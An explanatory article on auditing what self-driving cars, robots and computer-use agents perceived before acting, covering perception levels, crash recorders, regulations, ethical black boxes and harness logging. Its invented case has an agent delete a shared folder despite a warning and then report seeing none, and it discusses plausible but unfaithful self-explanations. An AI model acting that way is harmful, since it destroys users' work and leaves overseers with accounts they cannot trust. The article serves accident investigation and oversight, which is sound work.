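# Auditing what an embodied or computer-using agent perceived before it acted

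## What an audit of perception has to establish

An audit of perception starts from a known action by an artificial agent and is meant to establish the action's perceptual basis, meaning the information from sensors or a screen that the action depended on. The action is usually a bad one, such as a self-driving car hitting something within range of its sensors or a computer-using agent deleting the wrong folder.

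Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, describe accident investigation as asking what happened, why it happened, and how to stop it happening again. With perception, even finding out what happened is hard, because the evidence is in several places. Some is in files that an engineer can open, and some exists only as numbers inside a neural network. To learn whether something in the scene affected the action, someone has to test what the agent would have done without it, since no recorder captures that.

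### Three paths from sensing to action

Where an investigator should look depends on how the machine gets from sensing to acting. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. The traditional design is modular, with separate programs for separate jobs. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such design, used in an Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car scanned its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Once the software detected an object, it tracked the object, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a goal, which for a vehicle in a travel lane was generally to move along that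 lane with the traffic. From the goal and the object's earlier positions, the software generated several possible trajectories. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the software changed the motion plan or began hazard avoidance.

This design is fairly easy to investigate, since each program passes the next something with a name (an object, a class, a predicted path) that a log can record. But each program works only with what the previous one passes on. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that planners may work from delayed or coarse summaries that discard information in the original sensor stream. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how perception errors also pass down the chain and degrade planning and control.

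A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes most of the hand-overs because it is a single network that takes images and text and outputs robot motions or a driving path, sometimes with written reasoning. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires a VLA to output control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes the model as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over actions Aₜ given an observation oₜ. The observation consists of camera images, a language instruction and, for robot arms, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint positions. Aₜ is usually a "chunk" of several future actions.

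Both halves of that formula matter to an audit. Most VLAs receive only the current time step, so a cup that left the frame a second ago is no longer in the input. Because the model outputs actions in chunks, the robot can also be carrying out a motion computed from an older picture. If a model runs three times a second on a robot that takes thirty commands a second, each picture is used for ten commands, and the last goes out about 0.3 seconds after the first.

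Some systems called VLAs split the work between models. In the hierarchical designs that Kadam and Parsa describe, a high-level model outputs a subtask in words, or a path drawn on the image, and a separate controller carries it out. An investigator can read that subtask or path. In "dual-system" designs, a slow model passes only internal features to a fast one, so the investigator has no sentence or path to read.

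Computer-use agents, also called GUI (graphical user interface) agents, operate software by reading screenshots or interface data and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The model interacts with the computer only through a harness, the code that captures observations, builds the model's prompt, executes its actions and writes the log. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, and the same is true of auditing one.

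Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop in which the model requests a screenshot and the developer's application captures one, shrinks it if it exceeds the size limit, and returns it. The model responds with an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The application converts the coordinates to the real screen's scale and performs the click, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no further requests. A single response may contain a batch of actions, which the application runs in order. The model gets no new screenshot between these actions unless the batch includes one.

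The current screenshot is only part of what the model receives. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) list the inputs at each step as the instruction, a short history of recent screenshots and actions, the current screenshot, and any memories the system has retrieved from earlier tasks. The length of the history depends on the harness. The one in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) keeps the five most recent screenshots.

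Many agents also work from an accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements made for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains that the browser builds a web page's tree from its internal representation of the page. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) can give an agent the screenshot alone, the tree alone, or both. A tree and a screenshot of the same window may not contain the same things, so an investigator has to know which of them the model had.

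### Five levels

To ask whether an agent "saw" something is to run together five questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What has to be true | Where the repair lies if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The thing was within reach of a sensor or present on the screen | Sensor placement, or the design of the interface |
| Input | The thing was in the data the model received, after cropping, resizing, frame selection and truncation | The harness or other code between sensor and model |
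| Availability | An analyst can recover the thing from the model's internal representation or the system's object list | The perception component and its training |
| Authority | Changing the thing, with all else held fixed, changes the action | Training of the action, or a safeguard outside the model |
| Report | The agent's own account of what it saw includes the thing | The weight that people put on such accounts |

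None of these levels guarantees the next. The gap between exposure and input is the most mundane and probably the easiest to overlook. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness reduces a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen capture from 3456×2234 pixels to roughly 1372×887, less than a sixth as many, before the model receives it. The harness also leaves the user's terminal window out of its screenshots, though the window stays visible on the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) mentions dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the area the screenshot covers. The agent then appears to be failing at its task, when in fact it never received an image of the menu.

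An object can also appear in the input pixels without being available to the agent. A network compresses its input heavily, so a distant pedestrian who occupies a few dark pixels may leave no usable trace in the network. Similarly, in a modular stack, a sensor return may never become an entry on the object list.

An agent can detect an object without the detection affecting its action. Uber's self-driving software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary, and the planner did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can have the same problem, though it is harder to see in them. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates availability, whether the model represents the hazard, from authority, whether that representation affects the action. In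 the paper, "perceives" means that the information can be recovered from the model's representation and does not imply awareness. The paper also allows for a further fault, in which the part of the model that generates the trajectory cannot produce a safe one even when the hazard is known.

Something can have authority over a model's action without appearing in its report, because the model's text need not list everything that influenced the action. An agent can also report a warning that was never there, and a retrieved memory can put a dialog into the input that isn't on the current screen. The levels therefore give an order in which to ask questions, but reaching a later level doesn't imply reaching the earlier ones.

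Keeping the levels apart matters in practice because a repair at one level does little for a failure at another. A sharper camera will not help a planner that ignores what the old camera supplied, and more braking examples in training will not help if the harness crops out the pedestrian. Choi and colleagues make a similar point about screen agents, where misreading a window, overlooking a command inside a closed menu, and clicking a few pixels off target each take a different kind of evidence to fix.

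### An invented case: the warning beside "Delete"

Suppose an office manager asks a computer-use agent to clear old project folders off a shared drive. The agent deletes two without trouble. The confirmation dialog for the third also shows, in small grey type, that four people are editing files in the folder, and the agent clicks "Delete".

The investigator should rule out a missed click before examining perception. If the harness did not scale the coordinates back up to the real screen, the model may have aimed at "Cancel" but clicked somewhere else.

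A time-stamped recording of the display, made independently of the harness, would establish exposure if it shows the grey line before the click. The application's source code would only suggest exposure. The code may well add the line whenever other people have the folder open, but the line might have loaded half a second after the buttons, or another window might have covered it. A colleague's screenshot of the same dialog the next morning has the same weakness.

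To establish the input, the investigator needs the exact request that produced the click, including the image as the harness sent it. A sharp full-size screenshot in the harness's log folder is weaker evidence, because the image is shrunk after capture. At the MacBook's ratio, letters 12 pixels tall are less than 5 pixels tall when they reach the model, so the investigator should try to read the warning in the small image. The investigator should also check whether the model received any image of the dialog before it issued the click. After two folders, the position of the "Delete" button was predictable, and the model could have put the click that opened the dialog and the click that confirmed it in one batch. In that case, it issued the confirming click without seeing this dialog, and the repair would be a pause in the harness. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation of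 consequential actions to check before each action in a batch runs.

If the warning was legible in the image and the image arrived in time, whether it was available to the model depends on whether the model's internal activations encoded it. Good evidence would be a decoder that, using only those activations, reliably distinguishes dialogs with such a warning from matched dialogs without one, and that detects the warning in the activations from this step. Customers of a hosted model generally lack the access this requires, but they can send the same image back and ask whether it contains a warning. A correct answer is only suggestive, because the question directs the model to something the original task never mentioned.

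To establish authority, the investigator reruns the step many times with the grey line and many times with a neutral sentence in its place, keeping everything else identical. Repetition is necessary because agents behave differently from run to run. If the agent clicks "Delete" in 97 of 100 runs with the warning and 98 of 100 without it, the warning has almost no authority. If the counts are 30 and 98, the warning has a great deal of authority, and the incident was probably one of the 30 percent of runs where the agent clicks "Delete" anyway. An agent that disregards warnings needs different work from one that usually heeds them. A heat map with a bright patch over the grey line, or a sentence about the warning in the model's reasoning, would suggest authority but not establish it.

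When the manager asks what happened, the agent reports that it saw no warning. The transcript shows only that the agent gave this report, because it could have said the same thing if the warning was absent, if the warning was too small to read, or if the network registered the warning and the agent clicked anyway.

### The methods and the levels they address

Logging, or recording data at the time of the event, provides the main evidence for exposure and input. In a modular system, the logged object list can also provide evidence for availability. Winfield and colleagues want every robot to carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores sensor inputs, commands to the motors and relevant internal status.

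Replay runs recorded data through the system again to reconstruct what the input was and how the system interpreted it. Open-loop replay feeds the system the same recorded input regardless of what it does. Closed-loop replay lets the system's new actions change its later input, which requires a simulator or a live environment. Guan and colleagues note that an open-loop test cannot show whether a driving system would have recovered from its own mistake.

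Attribution scores each part of an input for its influence on an output, and analysts often display the scores as a heat map over the image. It is meant to assess authority, but input intervention does so more directly. The investigator removes, adds or alters something in the input and checks whether the action changes. Accident investigators already use the same counterfactual test to decide whether one event was a cause of another.

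Probing tests availability by training a small decoder on a model's internal activations to see whether a given fact about the scene can be recovered from them. Perception reports belong to the level of report. They are the agent's own statements about what it saw, either in its written reasoning before it acts or in answers to questions afterwards.

### Why the agent's account is not the record

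An audit needs more than the agent's own account, which is easy to get and fluent but is itself an output of the system under investigation. A log entry made by the harness records what passed through it at a given moment. If the agent is asked later, its answer is a new computation, on a prompt that may no longer contain the screenshot in question. Anthropic makes a related distinction between a transcript and an outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the auditor has to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

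An explanation written after an action cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written beforehand might have, but whether it did is again a question of authority, which can be tested in the same ways as the grey line in the dialog. The reasoning may also be missing from the file, because Anthropic's current computer-use models omit their thinking text by default, though developers can request a summary.

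Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the action, regardless of how plausible it sounds. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a component trained on explanatory text to write explanations. It may become very convincing even though nothing in that training ties its text to how the model reached its decision. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Faithfulness is also hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead use proxies for faithfulness, which, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), rest on different assumptions and may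 capture different aspects of it.

These accounts can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and argues that language models' explanations of themselves do help. An investigator can therefore use an agent's account to make a prediction and test it. For example, the agent might write that it noticed the warning but took the folder to be abandoned. If that account is faithful, the agent should not click when the dialog names the four people and the time of their last edit, and the investigator can run that version to find out. Winfield and colleagues make a similar recommendation about human witnesses, whose testimony can be unreliable. They say investigators should ideally use forensic evidence to corroborate any causal claim based on that testimony.

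## What vehicles and robots record about their sensing

A recording made while the machine was running is usually the best check on accounts of an accident. Vehicles and some robots carry recorders for this purpose. Many of these store a lot about how the machine moved but very little about what its sensors picked up, partly because manufacturers designed the older ones for vehicles with human drivers and partly because sensor data takes up a lot of storage.

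### How an onboard recorder works

Storage is limited and nobody can tell in advance which minute of driving will matter, so a recorder usually writes to a ring buffer, a fixed number of slots that it fills in order. Once all the slots are full, each new record replaces the oldest one. With 300 slots and ten records a second, the buffer holds the latest 30 seconds. UN Regulation 160, which governs event data recorders in cars and vans, calls this buffering "capture" and places the buffer in volatile storage, which loses its contents without power.

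A trigger, such as a measured value crossing a threshold, makes the recorder copy the buffer to permanent memory. The recorder usually adds a few more seconds of data and may lock the file against overwriting. The main trigger in Regulation 160 is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. This detects most serious collisions between cars but works much less well for collisions with pedestrians. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h, by conservation of momentum. The regulation partly covers this gap with other triggers, including the firing of a pedestrian-protection device such as a pop-up bonnet.

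Truck crashes are even harder to detect, since a 40-tonne truck that hits a stationary car at the same speed slows by less than 2 km/h. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA, in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), argue that sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system and the vehicle's last stop are unreliable signs of a crash. They also consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that must keep detailed data for several months.

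If no trigger fires, the recorder overwrites its record of the event. Winfield and colleagues put the time before overwriting at 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder.

The recorder also needs a common clock. Cameras, lidar and the driving computer may each keep their own time, and at 50 km/h an error of a tenth of a second misplaces the car by 1.4 metres in the record. Getting events in the wrong order can be more serious. If a detection is timestamped when it reaches the recorder, but a braking command is timestamped when the computer issues it, the car may appear to have braked before it detected anything. Engineers therefore synchronise the clocks over the vehicle's network and try to timestamp each reading when the sensor takes it.

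### Why raw sensing is seldom kept whole

An uncompressed colour image of 1920×1080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 6.2 MB. At 30 frames a second, one camera produces about 187 MB every second. Eight such cameras produce 1.5 GB a second, or 5.4 terabytes an hour, before lidar and radar add anything. Even 14 seconds of footage from all eight comes to about 21 GB. (A computer-use agent, which works from one screenshot at a time, has a much lighter load.)

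Video compression is the obvious way to reduce storage. At 8 megabits a second per camera, the eight cameras need about 29 GB an hour. The encoder discards detail that human viewers rarely miss, and it may smooth away a distant pedestrian. Compressed video is therefore good evidence of exposure but weaker evidence of the input, because its pixels differ slightly from those the driving software received.

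Event clips keep more detail for a shorter time. They depend on the trigger and can start too late. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist, loses track of the cyclist, and 20 seconds later turns across the cyclist's path and causes a collision. A clip that begins seven seconds before the collision contains the turn but not the moment tracking failed.

Logging only the object list takes the least storage. A hundred objects with 25 four-byte numbers each, updated ten times a second, need about 100 kB a second, roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the raw video. The list is direct evidence of availability, but it contains only what the software found. It has no entry for a pedestrian whether the software missed one or the road was empty, so an investigator also needs some images to compare with the list.

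### What the rules require

Most of the legal duties to record grew out of concerns other than perception, such as crash severity, liability and product conformity.

| Rule | Status and start date | What it covers | Does it capture perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160, event data recorders | In force; the EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024 | Vehicle motion, driver controls and restraints around a crash | No |
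| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | Time-stamped changes of control, emergency manoeuvres and failures | No |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | Not yet in force; objection period ends in late January 2027 | Time-stamped events, plus detailed data around a trigger | Yes, around a trigger |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Automated-driving events and data, including the surroundings | In part |
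| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety-related decisions by certain autonomous machinery | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | First set for August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Expressly only for remote biometric identification |

The event data recorder is the oldest of these devices. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* describes the traditional kind as storing several seconds of data, including speed, braking, steering and airbag timing, around any crash that fires an airbag or slows the vehicle too sharply. A US rule of December 2024 lengthens the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten, but the types of data remain much the same. An amendment to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises and regulators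 discussed in April 2026, would add interventions by advanced safety systems. An investigator could learn that automatic emergency braking had operated, but not necessarily what it had detected.

Investigators can interview a human driver after a collision, but SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that with no driver, the automated system might be the only source of information about what happened. Regulators have responded with a separate device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Under Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, the DSSAD stores a dated entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. The entries give times to the second, and a car travels 36 metres in one second at 130 km/h,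 the speed the regulation now permits.

Such entries show who was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that this can decide whether the manufacturer or the person on board is liable. An entry for "emergency manoeuvre" also implies that the system detected something, but an investigator cannot tell from the entry whether it was a pedestrian or a plastic bag.

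The draft Regulation 185, which covers automated driving in general, goes further. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes both the familiar list of events, such as activation or leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and time-series data around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Correction to the DSSAD annex* (2026) summarises a correction proposed in April 2026 that would make visual images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD: Proposal for amendments* (2026) lists a February proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on "detected objects" and the precision of the data. Together, images and an object list would let an investigator compare what was in view with what the software detected, which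 neither of the older UN rules makes possible.

However, an image in the recorder need not match the resolution or frame rate of the one the software processed. The regulation is also not yet law. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would probably enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation becomes binding when that period ends unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. Regulators also drew up a parallel global technical regulation, which matters for the United States and China because they do not belong to the UN type-approval agreement.

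China has a mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, *Intelligent and connected vehicle – Data storage system for automated driving* (2024). Its consultation draft sets separate recording requirements for two types of system, along with rules on data elements, storage, retrieval, information security and crash survival. In 2021, China's industry ministry called for such recorders to cover the driving environment as well as the state of the system, the driver and the vehicle's controls. That makes the Chinese approach more useful for auditing perception than Regulation 157, although "driving environment" can mean anything from a weather code to a picture.

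For robots outside road traffic, the closest thing to a recording duty in the EU is in the Machinery Regulation. Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying autonomy must be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. The purpose is to show a national authority that the machinery complies with the regulation. If a learned model steers a warehouse arm and a separate laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes too close, the duty would probably cover the software that processes the scanner's signal. It is much less clear that it covers the camera images from which the model chose the arm's motion.

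Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording, over their lifetime, of events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale, or monitoring its operation. The article explicitly requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, where the log must contain the input that led to a match. Cars fall largely outside the article because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

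As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### The ethical black box

Researchers have proposed a more specific recorder for robots, called an ethical black box. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) set out the idea in *The case for an ethical black box*. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned it into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

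The black box receives data from the robot's sensors, its motors and the program that chooses its actions. Data flows only one way, so that recording cannot change what the robot does. The paper acknowledges that a robot which consulted its own black box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule.

Each entry has a date, a time and a checksum (a short code that reveals whether the data has been corrupted). The fields cover the motors' target and actual positions, readings from touch, infrared and motion sensors, sound clips, camera frames, commands, replies, and a code for the robot's decision with an optional reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05 and two read 0.23 and 0.15, and the decision field contains "obstacle detected" as the robot turns left. An investigator can trace the turn from the sensor readings to the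 decision to the wheels. If the robot runs on hand-written rules, the same branch of code can turn the wheels and write the reason, so the reason is probably trustworthy. A reason that a language model generates has no such link to the action.

The sensor and decision fields are all optional, however, so a robot could comply with the draft without storing any images. The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. One of its example frames is 307,200 bytes, so recording one every ten seconds averages 31 kB a second, compared with 187 MB a second from a full video camera. But a robot moving at one metre a second travels ten metres between frames, and a child could run into its path and out again without appearing in any of them.

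The draft gives each entry both the black box's time and the robot's own. In its example log, a "Run" command sits between entries at 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but carries the time 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt". This is presumably a typing error, but in a real file an investigator would have to work out whether the robot had received the two commands together or eleven seconds apart.

Winfield and colleagues had earlier suggested that a more elaborate robot such as Pepper, which has two colour cameras and four microphones, should store both the raw audio and the text from its speech recogniser. With only the text, nobody could tell whether the robot had misheard a command.

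#### Mock accidents

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the black box in an accident staged in February 2024. Volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers, one of whom, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton and later collapsed while lifting boxes alone. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen these events interviewed the participants and then examined the log. The log was designed to store twelve values a second, covering the electrical activity of the arm muscles, the resulting decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

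The investigators wanted to know whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he might not have. But a fault that day had kept the muscle readings out of the log, so the investigators had only low confidence in this finding. The log's readings were also a second apart, so it could have missed a brief shove.

They were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because every value in the log went to zero as Paul fell. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected it. But according to the paper, a row of zeros could also mean a fault in the black box itself. The paper's remedy is a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. Perception records have the same problem, because a blank camera field might mean darkness, a dead camera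 or a broken connection to the recorder.

In hindsight, the investigators also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked more specific questions. They saw a danger in this too, because a log is persuasive even though it is incomplete.

An earlier, purely fictional case from the same research programme shows how a log can help explain an event it did not record. A care robot fails to raise the alarm when a woman called Rose falls at home. Its black box contains no record of the fall, but it does contain faulty sensor data and repeated losses of connection to the home's sensor network, which explain why the fall never registered.

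#### A black box on a hospital robot

In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues describe a prototype recorder they built for ROPOD, a project on robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. The recorder is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a database on its memory card. The design calls for a power supply separate from the robot's. A configuration file lists the data sources, and a software filter for each one converts its messages to a common format and adds them to the database. The plan was for the robot to copy its data to a central server after each mission, when it returned to charge.

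Some engineering choices affect what an investigator could later conclude. A filter can drop readings that have barely changed, which saves space but makes a gap in the log ambiguous unless something else shows that the sensor was still working. The recorder normally uses a message's own timestamp but substitutes the local time if there is none, so the file can mix times of sensing with times of arrival. Camera images are again the difficult case, and the paper suggests replacing the memory card with a solid-state drive if the recorder has to store them. It also notes that the available space determines how often the recorder must overwrite or move old data.

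### When a learned model is in control

Robot-learning laboratories often record more about sensing than the law requires cars to record, because they want the data for training. LeRobot, an open-source toolkit from Hugging Face, stores joint readings, actions, timestamps and the task instruction in tables, and camera footage as compressed video. RLDS, a format used for many shared robot datasets, divides an episode into steps that each contain an observation and an action. When a VLA controls the robot, such a log shows roughly what the cameras had in view and what the robot did.

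A robot's log may not show which image produced which motion. It pairs each command with the image taken at that moment, but a model that outputs commands in chunks computes many of them from an earlier image. To trace a motion back to its input, an investigator needs the exact model version, the time of each model run, the image after cropping and resizing, and every command the model output, including any the robot never carried out. Many vision-language-action models also start from random numbers when they generate a motion, so rerunning the model on the same image can produce a different motion unless the log includes those numbers. Most of this information isn't needed in a log made for training.

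In a modular driving system, perception passes a list of detected objects to the planner. If the list omitted a pedestrian, investigators could place the failure in perception or earlier. If it included the pedestrian and the car drove on, they could examine the planner. An end-to-end model has no such handover to record, so investigators with only the camera images and the resulting path can't tell the two failures apart.

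Some end-to-end driving models also output a list of objects, for training or for a display in the car. A recorder can store that list, but the path comes from the network's internal features, so the list may include a pedestrian who didn't affect the path or omit one who did. A legal requirement to record "detected objects" would therefore reveal less about such a car than about a modular one, even if both produced identical files.

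Recording a model's internal activations is seldom practical. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each represents the input as 1,000 units of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number. One run produces about 262 MB of activations, and ten runs a second produce 2.6 GB per second, more than the eight uncompressed cameras. Keeping the exact input, the model's weights and any random numbers takes far less storage, and auditors can use them to recompute the activations after an accident. Compressed video from the same cameras is only an approximate substitute for the exact input, because the activations computed from it may differ from the ones that produced the motion.

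## Recording what a computer-use agent was shown

A computer-use agent works from separate screenshots, so its harness can usually save every one. But the harness often alters a screenshot before sending it, adds other material to the prompt, and then waits several seconds for the model before it clicks. The saved screenshot can therefore differ both from what the model received and from what was on the screen at the time of the click.

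### From the screen to the model

*MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on a full Linux desktop, has a simple harness that gives the model a 1280×800 screenshot and its action history at each step. If a harness saves the same file it sends, the log contains the model's view of the current screen.

If the harness shrinks or crops the image before sending it to the model, it has to save the processed version. The company hosting the model may also resize images on its own servers, where the harness can't record the result.

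Older screenshots can also mislead an investigator. Suppose a harness keeps the latest five in the prompt, and the agent read a delivery address at step 2. At step 9, the model receives the images from steps 5 to 9. The step 2 image is still in the log folder, so an investigator could easily assume that the model could see the address when it typed the wrong one. To prevent this, the log needs to list the images in each request, in order.

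Screenshots that an agent retrieves from earlier tasks can also change what it does. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, with and without full-screen memories. According to labels from a language model, the memories lowered the rate of misread screens from 73.1 to 69.6 percent but raised the rate of clicks that missed their intended target from 27.5 to 36.1 percent. If a log leaves out the retrieved images, an investigator might attribute a mistake to the current screen when an old screenshot contributed to it.

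An accessibility tree needs its own record because it can differ from what is on the screen. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) notes that the trees in real applications are often incomplete, out of date or misleading. For example, a tree might list a "Send" button as enabled but omit a dialog that covers it, so an agent working from the tree alone would not know the dialog was there.

TACTILE is a software layer that combines the tree with text it recognises on the screen, then gives the agent a short, ranked list of possible targets. An application can have thousands of tree entries, so most never reach the model. TACTILE saves the full state separately from the short list, and an investigator needs both. An investigator with only the full state might think the model ignored a button that the software had removed from the list. With both, the investigator can tell whether the software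 failed to detect the button, filtered it out or ranked it too low.

Liu and colleagues also warn against mixing coordinate systems. On a high-density display, a button 400 units from the left edge of the screen can be 800 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot. A log entry that gives only "click at 400, 300" is ambiguous, and an investigator who guesses the wrong scale will look for the click in the wrong place.

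### Between the capture and the click

The screen can also change while the model is deciding what to do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The sample is small and comes from one virtual machine, and a faster model would shorten the gap, but web pages can change in much less time than the gaps measured.

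*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advert loads late and partly covers the spot an agent was about to click. The timeline below follows the same order of events. Its exact times are invented, but the gap is close to Xu's average.

| Time | On the screen | In the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | A link to an article | Captures a screenshot and sends it to the model |
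| 1.2 s | An advert loads over the link | Waits for the model |
| 6.4 s | The advert still covers the link | Receives "click at 640, 410" |
| 6.5 s | The advert receives the click | Performs the click |
| 8.5 s | The advertiser's website | Captures the next screenshot |

An ordinary log of this step contains the first screenshot, the click and the last screenshot. From these, an investigator can see that the model aimed at the article and ended up on an advertiser's site, but can't tell whether an advert had appeared between the first screenshot and the click or the link itself led there. Another screenshot at 6.4 seconds would show which of these happened.

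An investigator should also record whether the agent clicked on coordinates or named a page element. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the agent was deciding, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked on coordinates were vulnerable whenever the layout moved. Agents that named an element often avoided this problem, because the click either reached the right element or failed if the element had gone. An advert that loads late is therefore a much less plausible explanation for a wrong click if the agent named an element.

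Naming an element doesn't help if its meaning changes. In one test, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price was $500 when the agent looked but rose to $700 before it clicked the purchase button. The purchase would look correct in a log with only the first screenshot, while the agent would seem to have misread the price in a log with only the later page.

Jiang and colleagues propose a safeguard that could also help with auditing. Their software watches the page for changes to its structure, text and layout while the model is deciding, and cancels the action if it finds any. This reduces the time the page goes unmonitored to roughly a tenth of a second. If the harness saved a timestamped record of these changes, an investigator could see when the advert or the new price appeared.

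### Session videos and page replays

A video of the session would show the advert appearing, so it is good evidence of exposure but much weaker evidence of the model's input. In *MyPCBench*, people can watch the desktop through a live remote connection, but the agent receives only screenshots. A recording of the live feed would clearly show a notice that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots, even though the model never received it.

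Page replay has the same limitation, and it also shows the investigator a reconstruction that may differ from what the page displayed. A script in the browser saves the page's structure and each later change, and a player then rebuilds the page from those records. The rebuilt page may use different fonts, wrap lines of text differently, or load a newer version of an image, and it won't include a dialog that the operating system drew outside the page.

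Both are still useful alongside a log of the model's requests. If the clocks agree, an investigator can find the video frame from the moment of each screenshot and compare the two. Anything in the video frame but not in the model's image was lost in capture or processing.

### Capturing both sides of an action

ActionLens is a recorder that takes a screenshot before and after each action. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, built it as part of a system that saves successful computer tasks so that agents can repeat them cheaply. The agent's clicks and keystrokes pass through ActionLens, which handles each one in the same order:

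1. It assigns the next step number.
2. It captures a screenshot.
3. It records the requested action and information about where the request came from.
4. It performs the action.
5. It waits briefly for the screen to settle.
6. It captures a second screenshot.

For each step, ActionLens records both observations, the action's parameters, timestamps, the duration, any output from the software that performed the action, and any error message. It also records the screen size, the screenshot size, the mouse position and the scale between screenshot pixels and mouse coordinates, so an investigator can mark the exact point of the click on the screenshot. If an action fails, ActionLens still tries to capture the second screenshot and saves the step as an error, so an investigator can tell a failed click from one the agent never requested.

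ActionLens captures the first screenshot after the agent has requested the action, so it shows what the click was about to land on. In the timeline above, it would be the picture at 6.4 seconds, with the advert already there. ActionLens stores the agent's own views of the screen in a separate file, and the investigator has to match the two files by time. Someone who mistook the first screenshot for the model's input would wrongly conclude that the model had been shown the advert and clicked on it anyway.

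Neither file contains the full request to the model. Zhao and colleagues did not rely on the agents' own logs because those are not stable enough to replay from. This lets ActionLens work with several different agents, but if an agent's software shrinks an image or drops an older one, the recorder does not capture the change.

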